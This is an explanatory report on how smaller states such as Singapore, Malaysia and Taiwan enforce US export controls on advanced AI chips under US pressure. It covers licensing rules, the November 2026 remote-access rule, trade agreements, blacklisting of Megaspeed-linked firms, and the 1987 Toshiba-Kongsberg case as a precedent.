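# How smaller states enforce export controls on advanced AI chips under pressure from larger partners

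## What is controlled, and why does enforcement depend on smaller states?

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) processors to China. US companies design most of these processors, but factories in Taiwan make them, companies in Singapore place many of the orders, and data centres in Malaysia and other Southeast Asian countries house some of the finished machines. US officials have no powers of their own in the ports, warehouses and company offices of these places, so enforcement there depends on the governments of much smaller states. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are US partners but not treaty allies.

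### Chips, servers and licences

An advanced AI chip is a processor used to train or run large AI models that exceeds a performance threshold in US regulations. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which carry out many small calculations at once, and the US company Nvidia is the leading seller. The main measure is "total processing performance" (TPP), which combines the number of operations a chip performs per second with the length of the numbers it works on. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates 12 million TPP with about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. The regulations also cover a chip's performance relative to its size and how fast it exchanges data with memory and other chips, so a designer cannot easily avoid the controls by lowering one figure.

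Most buyers get advanced AI chips inside servers, computers that each hold several of the chips along with ordinary processors, memory and networking parts. Smugglers mostly deal in servers too. In its annual report for fiscal 2025, Nvidia listed server makers, system integrators and distributors among its direct customers. A chip may change hands several times before anyone uses it, and each seller relies on what the buyer says about the next sale.

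An export control is a rule that a listed good or technology may leave a country only with government permission. The government publishes a control list, which describes goods by their technical properties. An exporter whose product matches an entry applies for a licence and names the end user, the party that will use the good. Officials may approve, refuse or attach conditions. For some destinations they apply a "presumption of denial", refusing unless the applicant gives a strong reason not to. After delivery they may carry out an end-use check, a visit to confirm that the goods are where the buyer said they would be. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs this system.

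Diversion is sending a controlled good to a user or country other than the declared one. It often happens through re-export, which is sending on an imported good, or transshipment, which is moving a good through a port on its way elsewhere. Both are ordinary kinds of trade, and Singapore depends on them. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, told parliament in February 2025 that the country's trade volume is three times its gross domestic product, according to the Ministry of Trade and Industry's *Transcript of Second Minister for Trade and Industry Dr Tan See Leng* (2025).

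### The US chip controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began to require a licence for sending China any chip above a set performance threshold, or a computer containing one. The requirement covered Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then sold China chips just below the threshold, and BIS found that some chips outside the controls could train AI models nearly as well as the controlled ones. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) redrew the limits in October 2023.

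The 2023 revision also extended the licence requirement to more countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, according to Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026), and to companies headquartered in China, wherever their offices or data centres are. Exports to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur, for example, have needed a licence since November 2023. BIS restated the headquarters rule in May 2026 in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

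In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS announced the AI Diffusion Rule in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025). The rule would have imposed a worldwide licence requirement and sorted countries into three tiers, with Singapore and about 150 others in the second. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took eighteen months. In the meantime, a company in Singapore or Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy advanced AI chips without a US licence. HeadTopics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations, Blacklists Megaspeed* links that gap to the growth of data centres in the region that rented computing power to Chinese companies.

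US policy towards China itself loosened during the same period. President Trump announced on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could receive the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip though no longer its best. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below 21,000 TPP and below a set memory speed. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips before export, and sales of a product to China may not exceed half of that product's sales to US users.

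This policy covers only exports from the United States. Applications to send the same chip to China from Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia still face a presumption of denial. A Chinese company with an approved order can therefore receive an H200 from a US port, but a trader who ships it the same chip from a Malaysian warehouse without a licence breaks US law.

The November 2026 US rule, in force since the 19th of that month, formally removed the Diffusion Rule. It introduced licences for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, and for chips going to data centres anywhere that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Until then US law had mainly restricted physical shipments, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, and Chinese companies could rent what they were not allowed to import. (BIS now writes "super intelligence",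 or SI, where most people write AI, so its announcement of the rule speaks of "SI chips and servers".)

### How US law reaches a chip made in Taiwan

A country normally controls what leaves its own territory. A chip that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes in Taiwan and a freight company flies to Malaysia never enters the United States, so US law needs a further rule to cover it. The foreign direct product rule brings the chip under US law based on how it was made.

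Under the rule, a foreign-made chip is subject to US controls if the chip, the plant that made it, or a major component of that plant is the direct product of certain US-controlled technology or software. A factory in Taiwan that depends on US-designed machinery can therefore make chips subject to US law even if everyone who worked on them was in Taiwan. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2025), in the preamble to a rule on chip factories, stated that production of the most advanced chips requires US technology, software and tools. If that is right, the rule can reach nearly all advanced AI chips. In 2022 it applied to such chips when they were bound for China. It now applies worldwide, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the November 2026 rule kept that scope.

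BIS uses this power against foreign companies. In June 2026 the German manufacturer Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for supplying Huawei with sensors and automotive software without a licence. Huawei is a Chinese company on the US Entity List, which names foreign parties that need a licence, usually refused, to receive US-controlled goods. The goods were worth about $72 million, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *News and Updates* (2026). Bosch had produced them outside the United States, and US law covered them only through the foreign direct product rule.

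But Bosch reported itself, and a multinational of that size has strong reasons to stay on good terms with US regulators. A trading company with two directors and a rented office in Southeast Asia has much less to lose. BIS can cut off its future supply by putting it on the Entity List, but listing it won't recover servers that have already been shipped.

### One lawful server, from Taiwan to Malaysia

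Suppose a Malaysian data-centre company orders a server through an affiliate in Singapore, and everyone involved obeys the law. US law applies to the server throughout its journey, but the power to inspect it passes from one government to another.

The journey begins in Taiwan. Nvidia's annual report names TSMC and the South Korean company Samsung as makers of its silicon wafers, and Hon Hai and Wistron, both Taiwanese, among the contractors that assemble and test its products. At this stage, Taiwan's officials can visit the factory and open the crate at the airport. They can also stop the server from leaving if it is classed as a strategic high-tech commodity, Taiwan's legal category for goods that need an export permit. BIS has only paperwork, which since November 2026 has included a licence application naming the Malaysian end user. Singapore and Malaysia have nothing to inspect yet.

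The capabilities of Nvidia's chips are well known, but a factory making a chip for an unfamiliar designer may be unsure what it is making. BIS pointed out in 2025 that a contract may forbid the factory to study the customer's design file, and that a chip below the threshold when it leaves the factory can exceed it once another company packages it into a larger product. Taiwan's inspectors could open a crate of such chips and still not learn whether they needed a licence.

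The Singapore affiliate then receives and pays the invoice for the sale, but the server flies directly from Taiwan to Malaysia. Singapore's government can examine the affiliate's accounts and question its directors, but its customs officers never have access to the goods. On 27 November 2026, Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said that his government has no information about activities outside Singapore, cannot investigate in other countries, and needs those countries to supply evidence (The Straits Times, *Singapore has not confirmed reports of Nvidia shipment halts*, 2026). If the shipper sent the server through Singapore's port, customs officers would have access to it and, because Singapore law requires permits for the export, transshipment and transit of strategic goods, a legal reason to inspect it.

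In Malaysia, customs officers see the server arrive and officials can visit the data centre that installs it. By then, Taiwan can no longer track it. The United States can ask for an end-use check, but in practice it needs the host government's cooperation. HeadTopics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia* reports that Singapore has facilitated such checks, including one in June 2025 at Megaspeed, a data-centre company that both countries were investigating. Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, which suggests that the government had not routinely collected both. Power use can help show whether servers have been secretly moved out, because working servers draw a great deal of electricity.

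Chinese users could still gain access to the server after it is installed. If someone ships it onward to China, only Malaysian customs officers can stop it at the border. If the data centre rents it to a Chinese company, no hardware crosses a border, and only the operator's customer records show who is using it.

### Why Singapore's share of Nvidia's sales looks so large

In the year to 26 January 2025, Nvidia billed $23.7 billion to customers in Singapore, 18% of its revenue, up from $6.8 billion the year before. This figure has caused Singapore a lot of trouble, but it reflects where customers were invoiced rather than where the goods went. Shipments to Singapore came to less than 2% of revenue, according to IBTimes UK's *'Almost Always Shipped Elsewhere'*.

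Singapore's own figure is lower still. Officials found that physical deliveries made up less than 1% of Nvidia's revenue in one quarter of 2024, when the billed share was 22%, and that most of these deliveries went to large enterprises and the government (Ministry of Trade and Industry, *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls*, 2025). Ministers have since rounded this to 1% of Nvidia's chips, although it is a share of revenue, not a count of chips. It also covers a different period from the 18%, but the gap between the two figures is so wide that these differences hardly matter.

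Multinationals commonly centralise their purchasing in one office, and Singapore is a convenient location. IANS's *US Senator seeks 'complete accounting' of Nvidia chips shipped to Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang told a US Senate hearing in December 2026 that the country's tax treaties are one reason. Most of the buyers appear to be American. The Straits Times' *Nvidia’s CEO probe and Singapore ties* reports that US-based customers accounted for over 99% of the export-controlled data-centre products Nvidia billed to Singapore in the quarter to 27 July 2025.

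Several senators remain suspicious, partly because Nvidia switched later in 2025 to reporting revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and no longer lists Singapore separately. Huang told the hearing that Singapore's share "has never been 22 percent". That is surely right about where chips go, but it is wrong about billing, since Nvidia itself had published the 22% figure.

So the large billing share is poor evidence of smuggling. The small delivery share doesn't rule out smuggling by buyers in Singapore either, because Singapore's customs officers never see a server that a Singapore company buys and sends straight to a third country. Nvidia billed about $10.2 billion to Singapore in that quarter, so even the 1% left over from the 99% is around $100 million, enough to buy many servers.

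### Breaking US law and breaking local law

A shipment can break US law without breaking the law of the country it passes through. If a Singapore company sends servers from Malaysia to China without a BIS licence, the United States can fine it, indict its directors or put it on the Entity List. Singapore can act only under its own statutes. Its Strategic Goods (Control) Act follows control lists that groups of countries have agreed on, such as the Wassenaar Arrangement's list of arms and dual-use goods. The US chip controls are unilateral, and ministers told parliament in 2025 that Singapore has no legal obligation to enforce them. Balakrishnan argued that some 200 countries could each issue such measures, and Singapore could not be bound by them all.

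Singapore's government expects companies to respect foreign controls that apply to them and condemns the use of the country's good name to evade them, but breaching those controls is not in itself an offence under Singapore law. When a member of parliament asked about a March 2026 US indictment over the alleged diversion of AI technology to China, the home affairs minister, K Shanmugam, replied that Singapore "will only investigate and enforce breaches of our own laws". He added, in the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Investigating breaches of other countries’ export controls* (2026), that US authorities had not approached his government with information about any Singapore entities or persons involved.

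Prosecutors therefore look for a local offence along the route, such as a false customs declaration, a missing permit or a lie to the seller. Three people in Singapore now face fraud charges for allegedly misleading the US supplier Dell about who the end user of its servers would be, Reuters reports. The servers went on to Malaysia, and Shanmugam said in 2025 that it was not clear whether they stayed there. Because the charge concerns what the defendants told Dell, prosecutors can try to prove it without showing that any chips reached China.

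## Why would a state enforce another country's export controls?

International law does not require Taiwan, Singapore or Malaysia to keep advanced AI chips out of China. The United States relies instead on what these governments could lose, mainly access to its technology and market. Since 2025 it has more openly tied that access to export controls.

### What international law requires

Some export controls are a duty. Decisions that the UN Security Council takes under Chapter VII of the UN Charter bind every UN member, including those that had no vote. Resolution 1540, from 2004, requires states to control exports and transshipment so that nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, and the materials for them, do not reach non-state groups. Resolution 2397, from 2017, forbids supplying North Korea with industrial machinery under customs headings that include computers. If Singapore knowingly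 let an AI server leave for Pyongyang, it would breach international law. No resolution covers the same server on its way to Shenzhen, and China's veto makes one very unlikely. (Taiwan is not a UN member and follows such resolutions as a matter of policy.)

The 42 states in the Wassenaar Arrangement keep common lists of arms and dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses), but each state decides for itself whether to license a sale. Taiwan, Singapore and Malaysia are not members, though all three base their own control lists largely on the Wassenaar lists. Members add items by consensus, which has been hard to reach since 2022 because Russia is a member. The lists do not include the US performance threshold for AI chips. They may still cover a server for another reason, such as its encryption functions, in which case local permit rules apply.

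The chip controls are a unilateral US measure. Singapore's second trade minister, Tan See Leng, told parliament in February 2025 that his country had no legal duty to enforce such measures, but he also gave a practical reason for taking them seriously. "It is in our national interest to secure access to leading edge technology," he said, according to CNA's *Singapore does not condone businesses who use local ties*.

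### The dispute over US rules abroad

International lawyers distinguish a state's power to make rules about conduct abroad from its power to enforce them there. Through the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims the power to make rules about chips made in Taiwan, but it does not have the power to enforce them there.

One argument for the US claim is that a Taiwanese chip plant runs on US machines and design software, which came with conditions the owner could have declined. Another is practical: a control that stopped at the US border would miss most advanced AI chips. States also often claim jurisdiction over foreign conduct that threatens their security. BIS makes this argument in the preamble to the November 2026 rule, where it links rented computing power to weapons development and cyber-espionage.

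Critics reply that goods have no nationality. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying equipment made under US licences for a Soviet gas pipeline. The European Community protested that the measure had no basis in international law, Britain and France ordered companies to honour their contracts, and the administration backed down after five months. But those governments were US treaty allies with large markets, and Malaysia could hardly count on the same result.

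Washington can also change its rules without asking the governments that help enforce them. In January 2026, BIS relaxed its policy on the H200, but only for exports from the United States. Malaysian officials who stop an H200 on its way to China may therefore be stopping a chip that a US exporter could sell to the same customer.

China's government calls the US controls an abuse of national security, and it has laws to punish companies that comply with them. Under rules from January 2021, its Ministry of Commerce can forbid Chinese companies and citizens to obey foreign laws that unjustifiably restrict their trade with third countries. The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of June 2021 is broader: it forbids any organisation or individual to carry out or help carry out discriminatory foreign measures against Chinese citizens and companies, and it lets the injured party sue in a Chinese court.

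These laws conflicted with US policy in May 2025, when BIS presumed that advanced chips from Chinese companies, including Huawei's Ascend 910 series, were probably subject to US law wherever anyone used them. Selling, financing, storing or transporting such a chip could lead to US penalties, according to Mondaq's *US Commerce Department Announces New Export Compliance Expectations Related To Artificial Intelligence* (2025). China's Ministry of Commerce responded that anyone who implemented the US measure or helped to do so might be breaking the 2021 law. A data-centre operator in Malaysia with business in both the US and China could therefore face a penalty from one for obeying the other.

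China's objection in principle has weakened. In October 2025 it announced its own licence requirements for some foreign-made goods containing Chinese rare earths, though it suspended them a month later during a truce with Washington. Offending China is still a large commercial risk. China was Malaysia's biggest trading partner in 2025, with 17.7% of total trade, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports, says deputy minister*.

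### Tariffs in exchange for alignment

Under an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade, a country gets lower US tariffs than it would otherwise face in exchange for commitments that include export controls. President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed Malaysia's agreement in Kuala Lumpur on 26 October 2025. It set a 19% tariff, with exemptions for some goods. Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) expected a tariff of 24% or more without the agreement. MITI's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Malaysia–USA's Agreement on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) also warned of separate tariffs on semiconductors, of which Malaysia sold the United States RM56.2 billion in 2024.

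The main export-control clause in the *Agreement Between the United States of America and Malaysia on Reciprocal Trade* (2025) is Article 5.2. Its first paragraph requires Malaysia, "through its domestic regulatory process", to cooperate on sensitive goods through the existing multilateral groups and to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States". Malaysia must also ensure that its companies do not undermine those controls or "backfill" (supply customers that US sellers have had to drop). The second paragraph, on the Entity List, is weaker and calls for cooperation "with a view to restricting" dealings between Malaysians and listed companies, within the limits of Malaysian law.

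MITI told the public that Article 5.2 "merely" provides for cooperation and that Malaysian law governs how it is carried out. This is hard to reconcile with the text. The phrase about domestic process lets Malaysia choose the legal means, but the article plainly states a duty to align. MITI's answer on the article does not mention unilateral controls.

Article 5.1 has caused more argument in Malaysia, although it concerns imports. If the United States restricts imports from a third country on economic or security grounds and notifies Malaysia, Malaysia must adopt a measure of "equivalent restrictive effect" or agree to a timetable acceptable to both countries. Azmin Ali, a former trade minister now in opposition, called this the agreement's "most damaging clause", because a US ban on Chinese goods would oblige Malaysia to impose one too. Tengku Zafrul Aziz, then trade minister, replied that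 Malaysia need act only on concerns that both countries share (The Nation's *Malaysia defends US trade pact dubbed ‘act of surrender’ amid sovereignty concerns* reports both). The article refers to a "shared" concern but does not say who decides whether a concern is shared.

The United States makes few firm commitments to Malaysia in return for cooperation on export controls. Under Article 5.2 of their agreement, the United States "may" take Malaysia's cooperation into account in running its own controls, if it determines that Malaysia is cooperating. Article 7.4 lets either side impose new tariffs for security reasons, or act under its own law if it thinks the other has broken the agreement, with prior consultation only "when practicable".

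But Article 5.2 does not yet bind Malaysia. The agreement was still unratified in late November 2026, according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026). It takes effect 60 days after the two governments certify that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date.

Taiwan's agreement with the United States dates from 12 February 2026. The two have no diplomatic relations, so the parties are the offices that handle relations in place of embassies. The preamble of the *Agreement Between the American Institute in Taiwan and the Taipei Economic and Cultural Representative Office* (2026) refers to increasing "bilateral alignment on economic and security matters". The main benefit for Taiwan was a cut in the US tariff from 20% to 15%, which is not added to existing duties. That put Taiwan level with Japan and the European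 Union, as Focus Taiwan's *5 things to know about the Taiwan-U.S. trade deal* (2026) explains.

*Taiwan to curb AI chip exports to China*, in The Straits Times, reports a plan to add AI servers and the most advanced chips to Taiwan's control list. Discussing the plan in October 2026, Taiwan's economic affairs minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said some of Taiwan's controls would "correspond to American ones" because Taiwan had made "quite some commitments" in the agreement.

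The US Supreme Court ruled in February that Trump had exceeded his powers by using an emergency statute to impose the "reciprocal" tariffs, which ended the tariff that Taiwan's agreement was meant to lower. The agreement takes effect the day after both sides confirm in writing that they have completed their internal procedures (Ringel and Crosswy, *U.S. Signs Trade Deals with Taiwan and Indonesia*, 2026). In March, Premier Cho Jung-tai was still waiting for Washington to explain where the agreement stood. Trump had by then imposed a global 10% tariff under another law, so Taiwan faced a lower rate than the 12.33% average it had negotiated (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan-U.S. trade deal still awaiting U.S. notification*, 2026).

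That advantage may not last. Since 24 July 2026 the United States has charged a 10% tariff on goods from Taiwan and Malaysia under Section 301, a statute on unfair trade practices. Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, said that day that the rate was not final and would depend on a US investigation into excess manufacturing capacity, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026). In November US trade officials proposed 18% to 25% for Malaysia, with a decision due in early 2027. MITI wants the total held to 19% and notes that Malaysia was among the first to sign.

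Both governments also know that in January 2026 Trump raised the tariff on South Korea, a treaty ally, from 15% to 25% after its parliament was slow to ratify a similar deal. Taiwan's two main opposition parties then looked likely to approve Taiwan's agreement, even though one of them, the Chinese Nationalist Party (KMT), had questioned a clause on defence spending (Chung and Ho, 2026, *Legislature may start trade pact review on March 12*).

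### Blacklists, inspections and Congress

Unlike a tariff, which affects a whole country's exporters, an Entity List designation targets one company, and BIS does not have to prove an offence in court first. On 23 November 2026, BIS listed seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, all with links to the data-centre company Megaspeed. It cited a "significant risk" of their "being or becoming involved" in diversion, according to The Straits Times' *Three Malaysia-based entities among seven in S-E Asia on US trade blacklist*. One of them, a Singapore subsidiary of the Chinese technology group Alibaba, is contesting the decision. Alibaba says it has never diverted controlled chips, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

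A listing does not formally require the host government to act, but Malaysia responded within days. It promised to tell data-centre operators not to host the listed companies, lease them space or provide them with services, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. This goes further than the listing, which restricts the supply of goods, software and technology but not the leasing of space.

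Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the listing was far too weak. BIS did not attach a special version of the foreign direct product rule to it, so he argued that Megaspeed could keep buying foreign-made chips unless some other US rule covered them (HeadTopics' *US-Sanktionen* (2026)). The general rule for advanced AI chips appears to cover them, since it applies worldwide, so his conclusion that the listing has "ZERO effect" is probably too strong.

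The United States has used its blacklist unevenly. Before listing Megaspeed, BIS had added nobody since October 2025. It had not listed more than 100 companies flagged as security risks, including the Chinese AI developer DeepSeek, because the administration did not want to worsen relations with Beijing (The Business Times' *US blacklists Megaspeed chip firm linked to Nvidia scandal*). Smaller states may reasonably wonder why they should risk angering China when the United States was trying not to.

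BIS needs the host government's consent to carry out end-use checks, but it can put pressure on governments that refuse. Under a policy from October 2022, if a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can put the company concerned on its Unverified List, which brings extra paperwork and removes some licence exemptions. After another 60 days, BIS can begin moving the company to the Entity List. Because these restrictions fall on the company, it has a strong reason to lobby its government to let the inspectors in.

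On 17 November 2026, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said Singapore could facilitate US checks on how companies there use advanced chips, as it had at Megaspeed in June 2025. He added that Singapore already tracks the chips deployed in its data centres, according to The Straits Times' *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*.

The US Congress cannot summon a Malaysian minister, but it can put pressure on BIS, which gives the agency a motive to act quickly and visibly abroad. In January 2026, the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud computing (Li, 2026, *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access*). BIS imposed its own remote-access control ten months later. In November, House Democrats opened an inquiry into whether Nvidia had influenced the Commerce Department's handling of Megaspeed, and senators from both parties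 demanded explanations. Within the administration, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent complained on 13 November that Megaspeed was still not on the Entity List, and BIS listed it ten days later.

### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it or directed its writing, according to BIS's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The rule's text, in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), contains one control based on the country where chips are going and another based on who will use them.

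The first requires a licence to send advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries. BIS says the five present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and the Commerce Secretary can add others. BIS decides applications case by case. It considers US security, how effective the country's export controls are, and how well the country coordinates with BIS on enforcement, according to the National Law Review (2026).

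Buyers and users with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt from the licence requirement if the exporter files monthly reports on the parties, products, quantities and destinations. Google can therefore receive chips at a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian operator needs one for the same model.

The second control applies to data centres anywhere in the world. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that chips are going to a data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than 12,000,000 TPP, the measure of processing performance used for the chip threshold. (The control also covers companies from Macau and from other countries under a US arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran.) The definition of TPP is in a technical note to the US control list:

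TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add operations per second) × (bits in each number)

The 2 is there because a multiplication and an addition count as two operations. If a chip can work with numbers of several lengths, its TPP is the highest result among them. Nvidia's H100 can perform about 495 trillion multiply-and-add operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or roughly 15,800. It works twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, which gives the same TPP. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives about 760 chips. The commonly quoted figure of 750 comes from rounding the H100's TPP up to 16,000. The H200 has more memory but the same processing speed, so the number of chips is the same.

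Most servers of this type hold eight chips, so the threshold is about 95 servers. Newer chips reach it in smaller numbers. Nvidia's B200 has a TPP of around 36,000, so about 330 chips are enough.

The threshold applies to the computing power that Chinese companies can use, regardless of the data centre's size. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could rent 500 to Chinese customers and stay below it. Operators cannot avoid the limit by dividing chips between sites that work as one system, because the rule adds up "linked data centres", as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. The rule also counts access through an intermediary and computing power that a non-Chinese customer uses to train a model for a Chinese company. Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, are exempt.

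The control also applies after the chips are delivered. If a data centre starts serving Chinese customers above the threshold a year after its chips arrive, it needs US permission at that point. Data centres that were already doing so when BIS published the rule have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they risk losing future supplies.

BIS also used the preamble to reinterpret an older control on supplying chips "for" a Chinese company. It now says the control has always covered chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the computing power, and it advises companies that broke the control to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions about past deployments "contestable". The reinterpretation matters a lot in Malaysia, where people in the industry estimate that about half of data-centre capacity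 serves the Chinese market. Nvidia caps its cloud partners' Chinese business at 49%, just under BIS's threshold, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*.

These duties all fall on companies. The pressure on governments comes from one sentence in the rule's summary, where BIS says it will monitor for countries that "tolerate evasion" and consider a range of consequences. Three apply to the whole country: import restrictions, new licence requirements for advanced chips, and a lower status in the US export-control system, which can mean fewer exemptions and stricter review. BIS may also put the people and companies involved on the Entity List or temporarily bar them from receiving US exports.

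Import restrictions are an unusual threat from an export-control agency, but BIS runs the investigations that allow a president to impose tariffs on national-security grounds under Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act. The same statute worried MITI in 2025 because of Malaysia's semiconductor exports. The summary does not define "tolerate", so a government that investigates slowly or lacks the evidence to charge anyone cannot tell whether it is at risk.

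### Do the levers reward good enforcement?

The list of five countries gives little sign that governments get easier access to chips by tightening their controls. Singapore and Malaysia are both on it. Singapore had opened its own investigations in February 2025 and had charged three people with fraud, and Malaysia had required permits for exports of US AI chips since July 2025. Taiwan is not on the list, yet in October 2026 it still did not treat unauthorised exports of AI chips to China as a crime. The new rule is also less strict for Taiwan's chip designers than for those of the five countries. According to Holland & Knight, Taiwan's designers can qualify for the "authorised" status that lets a factory make advanced chips for them with fewer restrictions.

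BIS applies a presumption of approval to the United Arab Emirates and to a group of countries that includes Saudi Arabia, according to A&O Shearman, but Singapore gets case-by-case review. BIS may have private reasons to trust Gulf enforcement more, but large investment deals and good relations with the White House seem a likelier explanation.

The list has a reasonable defence. BIS chose the five for their risk of diversion, and passing a law does not by itself remove that risk. Malaysia did not require data centres to identify their end users. On 10 November 2026 its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence and no formal request from abroad. Taiwan has a different role in the trade. It mainly makes and assembles the hardware, so a licence requirement for shipments to Taiwan could disrupt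 the production that US companies depend on.

But this kind of risk depends heavily on how many chips a country attracts and who wants to rent them. The exemption for US companies likewise depends on the buyer's nationality, so a Malaysian operator cannot earn it through good conduct, however well its government enforces the rules.

Cooperation with BIS is one of the criteria for a licence, but it also depends on help from the US government and US companies. Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, said that her government asked for US help in the Megaspeed case and for information from the US server maker Supermicro, but received very little from the company (CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions*). Johari wants Washington to tell Malaysia which companies plan to bring in chips, so that officials can monitor them, according to Malaysiakini's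 *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*. Teo spoke to Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, the day after the US announcement, but Singapore stayed on the list. By Singapore's account, both acknowledged a "strong track record of cooperation" (CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements*).

Licensing decisions will be a better test of whether enforcement has benefited Singapore. It will have done so if BIS approves applications from Singapore faster than those from countries with weaker controls, or refuses fewer of them. A pattern will take months to appear. It is less clear how a government could leave the list altogether, because the rule's summary provides for adding countries but sets no conditions for removing one.

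The threat of losing supplies is already having an effect, whether or not good enforcement brings a reward. "You have to comply with the US rules and regulations," Johari told operators who want US chips. Malaysia's second finance minister, Amir Hamzah Azizan, said much the same a few days later. Anwar has been more selective. On 1 December he told parliament that Malaysia could accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the United States, because it had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry. He rejected any condition that would stop Chinese companies from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own market, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms*.

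## How did Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea respond to similar pressure?

Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea have faced similar US pressure from a stronger position, because each makes technology that the United States needs. All three are US treaty allies, the Netherlands through NATO and the other two through bilateral defence treaties. Japan's experience began earliest, with a 1987 scandal that led it to rewrite its export law within six months.

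### The Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg case

During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (COCOM) to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc. Each member enforced the lists under its own law. The lists covered computer-controlled milling machines that could move along more than two axes at once, because such machines can cut complicated curved surfaces, including propeller blades.

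In April 1981 Toshiba Machine, a company just over half owned by the Toshiba electronics group, agreed to supply the Soviet Union with four nine-axis machines for $17.4 million. Each was two storeys high and could shape a propeller nine metres across. Kongsberg Vaapenfabrikk, a state-owned Norwegian manufacturer, supplied the computer controls. A second deal, in 1983, added four five-axis machines for $10.7 million. All eight went to Leningrad, according to King's College London's *The Toshiba-Kongsberg case* (2014). Both companies had got official approval by describing the equipment as a less capable type.

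An employee of a small Japanese trading firm involved in the deal eventually told COCOM. The Christian Science Monitor reported in 1988 that Japan's trade ministry asked the companies about it and took their denials at face value. The ministry reopened the matter in April 1987 at US urging, and police raided Toshiba Machine's offices at the end of that month.

By then it was too late to prosecute anyone for selling the machines, because the three-year time limit had run out. The convictions in *The State of Japan v. Toshiba Machine Co., and others* (Tokyo District Court, 1988) concerned only 12 cutter heads and some software, which the company had sent in 1984 after Soviet complaints about the machines. The court fined Toshiba Machine ¥2 million, then about $15,700, and gave two managers suspended sentences of ten months and one year. The fine was less than a tenth of the value of the cutter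 heads, although the law allowed up to three times their value. The trade ministry imposed a much heavier penalty, barring the company from exporting to communist countries for a year, at an estimated cost of over $100 million.

Norwegian prosecutors charged one sales manager with giving false information, but a time limit of only two years prevented further charges under the export law. The government also announced the closure of Kongsberg's trading subsidiary.

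US officials said the machines had helped the Soviet navy make quieter submarines, and estimates of the damage to the US Navy ranged from $1 billion to $100 billion. But officials later contradicted one another about whether the propellers had become quieter before or after the sale, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Toshiba Unit, 2 Executives Guilty in Export Case*. The Tokyo court said there was no proof that the sale had harmed international peace and security.

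The US Senate did not wait for such proof before voting, at the end of June 1987, to ban imports of all Toshiba products for two to five years. Toshiba's US sales were about $2.5 billion a year, roughly 90 times the value of the two Soviet orders combined. The parent company's two top executives resigned the day after the vote. The police raids and the trade ministry's export ban came before the vote, so the Los Angeles Times (1987) was only partly right to credit it with making Japan's government and business take the matter seriously. The new law came after the vote. The cabinet sent a bill to parliament on 31 July, and parliament passed it on 4 September.

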